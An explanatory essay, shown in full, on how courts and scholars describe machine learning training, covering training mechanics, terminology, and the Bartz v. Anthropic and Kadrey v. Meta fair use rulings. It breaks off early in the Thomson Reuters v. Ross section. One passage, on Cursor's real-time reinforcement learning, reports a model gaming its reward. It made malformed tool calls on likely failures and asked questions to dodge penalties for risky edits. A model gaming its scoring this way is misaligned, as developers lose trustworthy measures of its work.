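# How courts and legal scholars describe machine learning training, and what follows from their descriptions

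## What training does, and the words lawyers borrow for it

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in older software. To build a spam filter this way, engineers start with thousands of emails that people have already sorted, then use a procedure they call training to adjust the filter until it sorts most of the emails as those people did. The chatbots and image generators of the 2020s are trained the same way, on far more data.

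The words used to describe training can affect legal results. A copyright judge may have to decide whether training copies a book or only draws general facts about language from it. A patent examiner asks whether a new way of training counts as an invention or as ordinary computing. A data protection authority asks whether a person's details remain in the finished program, and a legislator asks who should be responsible for a product whose behaviour changes after the sale. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, most of which challenge the training itself. Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford and has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.

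### One step of training

Training needs data, an architecture, a set of weights and a measure of error. The architecture is the design of a calculation, which sets out what goes in, how many layers of arithmetic follow and how the layers connect. The weights are the numbers the calculation uses, and training sets them.

At a 2023 workshop, about forty lawyers and computer scientists tried to agree on a vocabulary. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example of training, a model that tells whether today's temperature in New York is above or below average. Its one weight is the average, and training means calculating that average from past records. If the records cover thirty years, the weight doesn't reveal any single day's temperature, but if they cover only one day, the weight is that day's temperature. The same difference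 comes up in much of the later argument about whether models contain their training data.

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the training text reads "The dog barked at the cat", and the model, having processed the first five words, gives "cat" a probability of 0.10. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right word:

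error = −ln(0.10) = 2.30

A probability of 1 would give an error of zero. Now take a single weight, with the value 0.50. The training algorithm works out how the error would respond if that weight moved slightly. Say the slope is about 9, meaning that a tiny increase in the weight raises the error by nine times as much. The weight should therefore go down. To decide how far, the algorithm multiplies the slope by a small number that the developers set beforehand, the learning rate, here 0.0022:

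new weight = 0.50 − (0.0022 × 9) ≈ 0.48

With the weight at 0.48, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.12, and the error falls to −ln(0.12) = 2.12, which completes one training step. The numbers are invented, but real training uses the same kind of arithmetic. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for electricity network engineers, uses the technical name for this measure of error, cross-entropy.

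Real training adjusts all the weights at once, about 379 billion of them in the largest model discussed below, each according to its own slope. It averages the error over a batch of dozens or hundreds of examples before each step, then repeats with the next batch. A later batch may push our weight back up to 0.49, so the final value reflects every text that pushed on it, and no particular number in the file corresponds to the sentence about the dog. Cooper and colleagues speak of "echoes" of the training examples in the weights. A passage that occurs once among trillions of tokens usually leaves a faint echo, but repeated copies push the weights in the same direction each time, and duplication is one of the few factors known to make memorization more likely.

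Lawyers in particular have trouble with the difference between what training measures and what developers want. The error measures how well the model predicts the exact next word of the training text, but no developer wants a model that merely recites that text. Cooper and colleagues separate the *objective*, the mathematical function that training improves, from the *goal*, which is good performance on text the model has never processed. Someone who considers only the objective will conclude that training teaches the model to reproduce texts, while someone who considers only the goal will conclude that training turns the texts into general ability, and both are partly right.

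### From raw text to a product

Developers train current language models in stages. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published unusually full records of how it built six models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the stages for the largest.

| Stage | Data | What training rewards | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers, much of it machine-written | A higher probability for the next token | 15.1 trillion tokens |
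| Mid-training | More carefully selected documents, with long texts, reasoning and records of software agents at work | The same | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user | Outcomes that an automatic checker scores as successful | Five specialist versions, which the team then merged |
| Fine-tuning | Demonstrations of good answers | A higher probability for the tokens of the demonstration | 330 billion tokens |

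Reinforcement learning differs most from the worked step above because it supplies no right next word. The model produces a whole attempt, the checker scores it, and the adjustment makes successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team ran this training separately for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged the five resulting sets of weights by arithmetic in a few minutes.

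Other developers use the same stages in a different order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put fine-tuning first, then preference tuning (training on pairs of answers to favour the better one), then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares saved versions of models from several developers to study how these later stages change them, reports that the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and that one branch of Olmo 3 skips fine-tuning on demonstrations. Image generators now follow much the same sequence. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports from the year to April 2026 and finds all four stages in every one.

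The boundaries between stages are conventions. Cooper and colleagues stress that pre-training and fine-tuning are both simply training, and that developers draw the line between them for practical reasons. At the workshop, legal scholars had taken "pre-training" to mean preparing the data before training starts. The mistake is natural given the word, but it is a large one. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its main reasoning version. Pre-training and its two short follow-up stages took 47 of those days, so counting them as preparation would leave out more than four fifths of the training time.

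A name such as Olmo 3 also covers several sets of weights. Ettinger and colleagues made a base model and then, from it, one version that writes out its reasoning, one that answers briefly, and one for research. A new version also doesn't always start from random numbers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers transplanted part of their previous model's weights into the new model, then trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. A list of the data used in that training would therefore miss part of what shaped the model.

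The finished model produces only probabilities for the next token, so a developer or user needs a decoding rule to turn them into text. After "Harry", a model might put most of its probability on "Potter" and a little on "Truman". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it occasionally picks "Truman". This random draw is usually why a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days, and its weights may well not have changed. In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, though Lemley and Cooper note that a change of hardware or numerical precision can alter it.

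Most people use a model through a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, in which the company adds instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, search tools and limits on use. A filter can stop a passage that the model has memorized from reaching a customer. Testing the product therefore shows a court what the public can get from it, which is sometimes the legal question, but reveals much less about what the model's weights contain.

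### What developers choose

Developers choose the training data. The K2 Team picked its mixture of sources by predicting how each candidate mixture would score on standard tests after full-scale training, and settled on one heavy in web text. Developers also choose the objective, including which words count toward the error. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a fine-tuning set of 9 million samples and 44.5 billion tokens, of which only 27 billion contribute to the error. The developers masked user messages, system instructions and tool results, so the fine-tuning trains the model to produce only the assistant's side of the conversation. They also screened the set against the tests on which they would later report scores. Finally, developers decide when a model is good enough to release and which filters to put around it.

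Developers do not set a model's individual weights or write its outputs. Lemley and Cooper point out that developers typically cannot tell which information a model has kept, or where. Both treat this as an open scientific problem and reject the idea that companies are hiding the answer.

When a developer dislikes a model's output, it usually trains the model further with different data or a different objective. The K2 Team's small models tended to get stuck repeating text after long training on lengthy tasks, so the team paired examples of the repetition with better continuations and briefly trained the models further on the pairs. This control is real but indirect, more like breeding an animal than drafting a document. A lawyer can therefore truthfully tell a court that the company determined how its model behaves, even if the opposing lawyer is also right that nobody at the company chose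 the sentence in dispute.

### After release

In ordinary use, a chatbot calculates its answers using the weights set during training and does not change them. It can still appear to learn during a conversation, because the system includes the earlier messages in each new input. Researchers call this effect in-context learning, an unhelpful name because no training takes place.

Many products now also carry information from one conversation to the next. The system saves notes about the user and inserts them into later inputs, or a developer revises the standing instructions based on what went wrong. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* treats these methods as the half of "continual learning" that is already arriving, because they are cheap and people can inspect and reverse them. Routinely changing a deployed model's weights is harder, because a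 company would need to guard against poisoned data and lost abilities and know how to undo a bad change.

Separately, developers replace their models with newer versions, which they may train on customers' conversations. This is a form of learning from users, but it happens in the developer's data centre, subject to the developer's tests, usually weeks or months after the conversation.

In 2026, Cursor shortened the interval to hours for Composer, the model behind the coding assistant it sells. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores, uses the scores to adjust all the weights, tests the result, and puts it into service if the tests show no serious decline. A round takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison,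 the assistant's edits survived in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

The same account illustrates how training can produce outcomes that nobody chose. The assistant sometimes has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. The team at first threw out examples with malformed calls, so a malformed call could never earn a bad score. As a result, training produced a model that made malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the share of answers containing an edit began to drop, because the model could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the scoring.

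Composer's model does not change its weights in use, so it does not meet a strict definition of continued learning. Each request runs on a fixed set of weights that Cursor staff have built and tested. But a customer who uses the product on Monday and again on Friday may get different weights, partly because of what other customers did in between. Under a rule about products that change after sale, that could reasonably matter more than whether the weights change during use.

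Large online platforms have also sent frequent weight updates for years to the models that rank posts and products. Baseten, a company that runs models for other firms, offers a process that takes a model from training to live service in roughly an hour and logs which version answered each request. Baseten says that products serving hundreds of distinct models to different users are still to come. MVTec has added a continual-learning feature that adapts its image-recognition software to changing production conditions in factories, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). In November 2026, in an experiment that involved no customers, a research team let a language model with 27 billion weights examine its own failures on mathematics problems and edit its weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports a gain of 6.6 percentage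 points on 490 problems new to the model. These cases don't show that a general-purpose chatbot rewrites itself as it talks, but they are a reason not to write "the weights never change after release" into a statute.

### Words with two meanings

Much of the confusion starts with vocabulary. Computer scientists have given everyday words technical definitions, but the words still carry their everyday meanings whenever a lawyer or journalist repeats them.

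*Train* causes the least confusion. For a computer scientist it means adjusting weights to reduce an error, with no teacher and no instruction, and Lemley and Cooper think that legal writers mostly understand it that way. *Learn* is more ambiguous. Its technical sense covers the same adjustments, or the improvement that results from them, but in ordinary speech learning implies someone who understands. A writer can switch between these senses within a sentence, as in "People may learn from books freely, and the model learned from books, so the company needed no permission." The conclusion might be right, but using the same word for both people and models doesn't establish it.

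The word *memorize* misleads in several ways. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, but training treats the passages that a model memorizes exactly like the others, and the term describes only how the weights turned out. Cooper and colleagues also found people using the word for a model's ability to imitate an artist's style, which the technical definitions exclude. Researchers detect memorization mostly by extraction, which means prompting a model to reproduce a passage. Lemley and Cooper insist that the passage comes out because the weights already encode it, not because the prompt creates the copy, and that a failed attempt does not prove the passage is absent. The amount memorized varies too widely between models and between books for any general figure to be reliable.

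Neural networks take their name from the brain. Each "neuron" is a small calculation that uses weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the result on. Biology inspired the early designs, but that is not evidence that the software reads or remembers as people do.

Some participants at the workshop wanted to replace such words with ones that have fewer human overtones. Lemley and Cooper would keep them. They compare them with legal terms of art such as "copy" and "transformative," which confuse outsiders just as badly but which nobody proposes to abolish. I think they are right, and that the same goes for any trade's vocabulary, as long as whoever uses the word in court explains it. A new word for memorization would keep a judge from picturing an actor with a script, but the judge would still have to find out what the weights encode.

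### False, partial, disputed

Legal descriptions of training go wrong in different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

A *false description*, or misconception, is one that actual practice contradicts, so a technical report or a competent witness can refute it. It is false, for example, that pre-training is the preparation of data, or that an ordinary chatbot adjusts its weights during each conversation. It is also false that a model is a folder of documents from which it retrieves answers, although the system around the model may include a search tool that retrieves documents.

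A *partial description* is true of some of the practice but wrong when applied to the whole. Courts and companies often state that models learn statistical patterns. Lemley and Cooper call this oversimplified rather than wrong, since the pattern is sometimes an entire passage of a particular book. Similarly, "the weights are fixed" is true of one version while it answers a question, but not of Cursor's product over a week. A description can avoid this error by naming the model, the stage and the moment it covers.

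A *disputed analogy* is one that people can disagree about even when they agree on every technical fact. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, boasted in 2022 of compressing a hundred terabytes of pictures into a file of a few gigabytes. Information theory supports the word "compression", because a model that predicts text well can also be used to encode it in fewer bits. Some legal scholars reject the comparison because most people will think of an MP3 file, from which anyone can recover the whole song. Both sides accept that models memorize some works, but they disagree about which resemblance should count for copyright law, and no experiment can settle that question. Comparing training with a person's reading raises the same difficulty.

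Calling an opponent's analogy a misconception implies that science has settled a question that is for the judge to decide. Lemley and Cooper make roughly this complaint against scholars who dismiss memorization as a "fallacy" because a model is not literally a filing cabinet. The opposite error is to treat a plain mistake about the technology as just another reasonable view. A false description can also be harmless, as when a judge repeats one in the background section of an opinion but decides the case on other grounds.

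## Training as reading: Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled, two days apart, on whether an AI company may copy books to train a language model without the authors' permission. Both found for the company on the training itself, but they disagreed about whether training a model on books is roughly like a person reading them, an analogy behind much of the argument. William Alsup relied on the analogy twice in his reasoning in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Vince Chhabria rejected it in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) and criticised Alsup by name, but ruled for Meta on other grounds.

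### The four factors

American copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so anyone who copies a whole book without permission infringes unless a defence applies. Fair use is the defence that matters here. Congress wrote four factors into section 107 of the Copyright Act, and judges weigh them together:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask mainly whether it is transformative, and also whether it is commercial.
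2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets more protection than computer code.
3. The amount copied, measured against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. The effect on the market for the work, above all whether people will buy or use something else in its place.

The defendant has to prove fair use. A company that loses doesn't necessarily have to stop, as Chhabria points out, because it can pay for a licence. Judges also assess each distinct use of a work separately, as the Supreme Court did in its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince. In Bartz, Judge Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

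Both rulings came at summary judgment, where a judge can decide a claim without a trial if there is no real dispute about the facts. Because Anthropic had asked for judgment, Alsup had to accept the authors' version of any disputed facts.

### Two arguments for copying by machine

Legal scholars had defended this kind of copying for years, with two arguments that lawyers often merge. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, developed the first, which concerns *non-expressive use*. A plagiarism detector copies whole student essays and a search engine copies whole web pages, but nobody reads those copies for the writing, and on Sag's account the software isn't a reader either. He argues that copyright protects an author's expression as it reaches other people, so copying that never delivers the expression to anyone should normally be fair.

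In *Fair Learning* (2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that a developer who copies works to get at what copyright leaves free, such as facts, ideas and patterns, should usually have a fair use defence. A company training a self-driving car, for example, needs photographs of stop signs for the signs, not for the photographer's composition. They also argued that because a training set can contain millions of works with thousands of owners, a duty to license them all would in effect be a ban. They were less confident that fair use should protect systems built to imitate the expression itself.

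In popular use, the second argument became the claim that software may learn from books as freely as people do. That claim assumes that a machine reads as people do, but Sag's argument depends on the opposite, so a company can't fully rely on both.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, gave the most prominent official reply to the popular version, about six weeks before Alsup ruled. The Office denied that training is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning. It objected first that people can't copy freely in order to learn either. A student can't copy every book in a library for the sake of education, but has to buy or borrow them. It also thought the two kinds of learning differ in ways that matter legally, since people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers make perfect copies and end up with a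 model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. The Office quoted law professor Robert Brauneis for the broader claim that copyright's exclusive rights presuppose human limits. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the Office concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

### How Alsup described Claude's training

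Anthropic wanted to own "all the books in the world". In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded over seven million pirated copies. From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on print books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent internal library, and engineers picked subsets of it to train each model.

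Alsup counted four main kinds of copying in the training. Engineers made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, then a tokenized copy, which they copied repeatedly during training. The fourth, according to the plaintiffs, was a compressed copy held in the finished model. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't practically estimate the total number of copies.

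Most of this matches ordinary practice, except probably Alsup's statement that tokenization removed the endings of some words, so that "studying" became "study". Older search software does that, but developers of language models normally split words into pieces and keep all the pieces, because the model has to learn when to write "studying". The ruling did not depend on this detail.

The claim about compressed copies mattered more. Alsup assumed that the models had memorized their training books almost word for word and could have recited them. This is too strong as a general statement about language models, because memorization varies widely, but it was a proper assumption at summary judgment. It also made the ruling more useful to AI companies than a finding of little memorization would have been, because Alsup held that training was fair use even if the model had kept everything.

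Alsup could go that far because Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its customers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage. He compared the filters with Google's limits on how much of a scanned book Google Books users could see. He said more than once that infringing outputs would make it a different case.

### The reader and the schoolchildren

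The authors suing Anthropic in *Bartz* introduced the comparison with human learning. They argued that using books to train Claude was like using books to train any person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Law professors supporting the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* explained the logic of this seemingly odd argument. A copy that serves the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair use. Books exist for people to read, so if training is a kind of reading, the company was using the books for their ordinary purpose without paying.

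Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones. People may have to pay to get a book, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". When the plaintiffs added that Anthropic had meant to capture their creative elements, he treated this as the same argument. A person who read all the modern classics, memorized them and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright, he held, because copyright doesn't extend to methods, concepts or principles.

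Finally, the authors replied that computers shouldn't be free to do everything people do. They cited a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that had used material from a competing tool to train its own tool for finding court opinions. Alsup distinguished that case because Ross's tool didn't generate new text. (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that when the Third Circuit also ruled against Ross in September 2026, it stressed that this was not a generative AI case.) Alsup found Anthropic's training "quintessentially transformative" and compared its models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer".

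Alsup made this comparison under the first factor but not the third, where he reasoned that a model needs billions of words, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other. He used it again under the fourth factor. The authors said that training would lead to an explosion of competing books, and Alsup assumed they were right. But he wrote that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce more competitors. In his view, Congress wanted original works and had not set out to protect authors from competition.

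### The pirated library

Alsup then rejected Anthropic's argument that training excused the seven million downloads. Anthropic had said that it copied the books only for training, so whatever justified the training also justified every step towards it. Alsup found that building a library was a separate use. Anthropic never trained on some of the pirated books, and it kept copies "forever" even after deciding not to use them again. Employees described a research library for whatever the company might need. Each pirated copy replaced a sale, and every fair use factor counted against building the library this way.

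Alsup doubted, though he did not have to decide, that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He did allow the scans of purchased books, but on a narrow ground. Anthropic had paid for each paper copy and destroyed it, so the scan replaced the paper copy and nobody outside the company received either.

The reader comparison fits this half of the ruling rather well, since Alsup had already said that readers may need to pay for access. The Copyright Office had used the same fact as an objection to the comparison. But Alsup based his library holding on what Anthropic had done with the files, not on the comparison.

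### Chhabria's answer

Thirteen authors, among them Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences but found that individual authors, rather than publishers, mostly held the rights it needed. After the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta trained on books from the pirate library LibGen instead. The files it downloaded included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

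Chhabria found the first factor easy to decide. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, and they use Llama to edit email, translate text or write code, so he considered the purposes different and Meta's use highly transformative. He addressed the comparison with human readers only because the law professors had raised it in support of the authors, and he rejected it for two reasons. One was technical. He wrote that training removes a word from a text, has the model predict it, updates the model's "general understanding of language" according to the result, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. He said this is "not how a human reads a book". His description is close, although models like Llama predict the next token rather than fill gaps in the middle.

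His other reason was that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, whereas Meta copied books to build a tool that anyone can use to create. This difference in scale favoured Meta, because a tool for everyone leads to much more new expression. The professors had offered the comparison as a reason to find against Meta, so rejecting it helped the company.

Chhabria didn't accept the non-expressive argument either. Meta said that it had used the books only for their functional elements, the statistical relationships between words. Chhabria replied that those statistics are the product of expression, because writers express themselves through word order, word choice and syntax. Google's book search would work as well on volumes of gibberish, but a language model needs good writing. Alsup had likewise accepted that Anthropic valued the books for their expressive qualities.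 That made Sag's argument harder for him to adopt and may explain why he relied so heavily on the comparison with human readers.

In analyzing the fourth fair use factor, market effect, Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of training to teaching schoolchildren to write. He said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He called the analogy "inapt" and said it did not justify brushing aside the most important factor.

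Chhabria then set out what he thought the authors should have argued instead. They had claimed that Llama could reproduce their books, but Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract training text, never obtained more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. They had also claimed lost fees for training licences. Chhabria, like Alsup, refused to count these. Every successful fair use defence deprives somebody of a possible fee, so counting that loss would decide every case for the copyright owner.

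That left *market dilution*. Users of a model trained on books may produce so many new ones that human authors lose sales and give up writing, even if no new book copies an old one. Chhabria expected the harm to vary. He thought readers would still want Agatha Christie, but a flood of AI-generated mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding any readers. He also thought gardening guides, news and romance were more exposed than memoirs. He added that the harm should be measured against a world in which developers train models without copyrighted books, not a world without models.

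Meta and several law professors answered that a model's outputs should count as market harm only if they infringe, a view Sag had also taken. Chhabria thought that a machine-written romance substitutes for a human one when a reader buys it instead, whether or not the text is similar. Older cases hadn't raised the issue because they compared one new work with one original, or concerned tools that could only lead people to existing works.

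Meta won because the plaintiffs presented almost no evidence of market dilution. They never mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion, though Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) reports that Judge Chhabria kept asking about it at the hearing. Meta offered expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly afterward. The plaintiffs offered a few paragraphs from one expert about AI-written books on Amazon, with nothing on whether Llama could write such books or whether they competed with Silverman's memoir. Chhabria wrote that any real evidence of dilution would have sent the question to a jury. He limited his ruling to the thirteen plaintiffs and denied that it made Meta's training lawful in general.

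The judges also parted on piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a separate use but judged them in the light of their final purpose, training, and so excused them. The facts explain some of this, since the record gave him no sign that Meta had downloaded books for anything else, whereas Anthropic had kept a general library. But he also stated that he disagreed with Alsup's approach. Side by side, the results were these:

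| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scans of purchased books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use, with the reader comparison | For | Against | For, without the comparison |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount | For | For | Against | For |
| Market | For, with the schoolchildren | Neutral | Against | For, because the authors lacked evidence |
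| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

### The comparison, point by point

Training a model on a book requires copying it, and Anthropic made many copies, whereas a person can read a book without copying it and so needs no fair use defence for reading. The comparison with reading may show that learning from books is an acceptable purpose, but it doesn't help much with the fair use question of whether that purpose justifies the copies.

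Training also differs from human reading in scale. Someone who finishes a book a week for sixty years will read about 3,100. It would take more than two thousand such readers to get through Anthropic's seven million copies, though that total included duplicates and books it never trained on. Whether quantity should change the legal answer is a policy question. Alsup thought the need for so much text made the use of any one book more reasonable. The same number could also be a reason to make companies pay, since the licence fee for each book might be small. Chhabria expected developers and publishers to start negotiating in bulk once they had to.

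The difference in speed is clearest after training. A writer who has learned from other novelists still produces one book at a time, but a company can run many copies of a finished model at once. Engineers can measure this difference, and nobody disputes it, but copyright law doesn't limit how fast a lawful competitor may write. To count speed against a developer, a judge has to decide, as Chhabria did, that a large enough increase in output changes the kind of competition.

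The comparison between training and reading holds up better on retention than its critics allow, at least as far as users are concerned. People forget most of what they read but sometimes memorize whole poems, and models likewise don't keep most of their training text word for word, though some memorize whole passages. A person who recites a protected poem to a paying audience may infringe, and so may a company whose product prints it. The technical difference is that a company can duplicate the weights and distribute them, which nobody can do with a memory. Judges in other cases have had to decide whether memorized text inside the weights is itself a copy under the law.

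Policy matters most on the question of competition with authors. Alsup took the purpose of the Copyright Act to be producing more original works, and on that view a flood of new books isn't a harm, whoever wrote them. Chhabria took the purpose to be preserving the incentive for human beings to create, so books that drive human writers out of the market defeat it. Copyright can encourage a schoolchild who learns to write, and perhaps a person who uses a model to write a book, but the model itself needs no encouragement. An economist could estimate how many sales human authors lose, but neither judge had such an estimate in front of him.

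The market dilution theory has a causation problem. Each author sues over a few books, and removing them from the training set would leave the model about as capable and the volume of competing works about as large. Judge Chhabria answered that the fourth fair use factor covers the effect of everyone doing what the defendant did. That is the standard rule, but it lets one author recover for harm that comes almost entirely from the copying of other people's books.

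### Without the comparison

Alsup's finding on the first fair use factor would stand without his analogy to human readers. Chhabria rejected that analogy and reached the same finding just by comparing the purpose of the books with the purpose of the model, and Alsup had equivalent facts. Alsup's finding on the third factor rests on the volume of text and the absence of infringing output.

Alsup's treatment of the fourth factor, market harm, is thinner. He assumed that training would lead to a flood of competing books, but compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well and said the Act doesn't protect authors against competition. To support that principle, he cited a case in which a games company copied a console maker's code to make compatible cartridges. Chhabria read that case as covering competitors who don't benefit from the creative expression they copy, and Alsup had already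 accepted that Anthropic chose books for their creative expression. A judge who rejected the schoolchildren comparison and agreed with Chhabria about the precedent might well have sent *Bartz* to trial on market harm, provided the authors had stronger evidence of it than the *Kadrey* authors produced.

Meta would have won *Kadrey* whether or not Judge Chhabria accepted the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write. If he had accepted it, he would have ruled for Meta on broader grounds and without warning future defendants.

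### After June 2025

President Trump gave the popular version of the argument at an AI event in Washington on 23 July 2025. He said that a person who reads a book or an article gains knowledge without breaking copyright law or having to make a deal with the publisher, and that no AI programme could succeed if it had to pay for everything it studied. He did not mention that a reader normally gets the book lawfully, a point both Alsup and the Copyright Office had made.

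Alsup had ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. In August 2025 Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, in a deal that covers only past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's approval to July 2026 and presents the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Anthropic had already won on training, and the settlement was for acquiring and keeping pirated copies.

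The Justice Department filed a statement on 1 September 2026 in the combined lawsuits that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI in New York. Citing its interest in American leadership in AI, the Department of Justice (2026) urged the court to hold that training is fair use. The law firm Sterne Kessler (2026) quotes its description of training as copying works to "feed data into the model as learning material", wording in which the department implicitly compares the model to a student without defending the comparison. On dilution, the department noted that people use language models to create, and called Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed" even apart from that, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), Sag welcomed the statement, which treats the training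 process separately from any infringing output.

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases, approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models "learn" from the works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers say that the companies made unlicensed copies to build competing products. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein not to rely on either California ruling. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) calls dilution a speculative collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights. Sag concedes that a narrower "indirect expressive substitution" might count in the right case, so his position is somewhat closer to Chhabria's than the Justice Department's is. Stein had not ruled on fair use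 by 11 November.

Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics say that Claude produces competing lyrics, and Anthropic replies that users cause any lyrics that appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports. She seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. On 4 November, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000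 songs, with permission to amend, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup did not have to distinguish between kinds of output, because the plaintiffs alleged no infringing ones.

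## Training as copying by a competitor: Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* cited a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, which Alsup distinguished because Ross's product wrote no text. That ruling came from a lawsuit Thomson Reuters filed in May 2020, before ChatGPT was released. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on AI governance, reports that Ross closed its service the next year and blamed the cost of the case. The litigation continued, and judges have now ruled three times on nearly the same facts, describing the training differently each time. The latest ruling, on 29 September 2026, came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It is the first American appellate decision on whether training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use.

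### How Ross built its tool

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, publishes judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and adds headnotes that its own editors write. Each headnote states one point of law from an opinion, in 800 characters or fewer where possible, and links to the passage it summarizes. The editors generally follow the court's language. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, recounts that three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to do legal research without keyword searches. A lawyer would type a question in plain English, and the tool would return the most relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

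To train a model for this, Ross needed questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, for what Thomson Reuters said was over a million dollars. Each memo had one question and four to six quotations from opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

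The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The real examples are under seal, so the trial judge made one up in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025). His headnote begins "Originality, for copyright purposes, means that the work was independently created", and his memo question is the same sentence with a question mark. The passage graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

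Ross's engineers converted the memos into numbers and ran them through a program they called a "Featurizer", which made calculations on the text. They used 80% of the memos for training and the other 20% to check the result. One standard way to train a ranking model, whether or not Ross used it, is to have the model score each passage and then compare the passages in pairs:

error = ln(1 + e^−(score of the great passage − score of the irrelevant passage))

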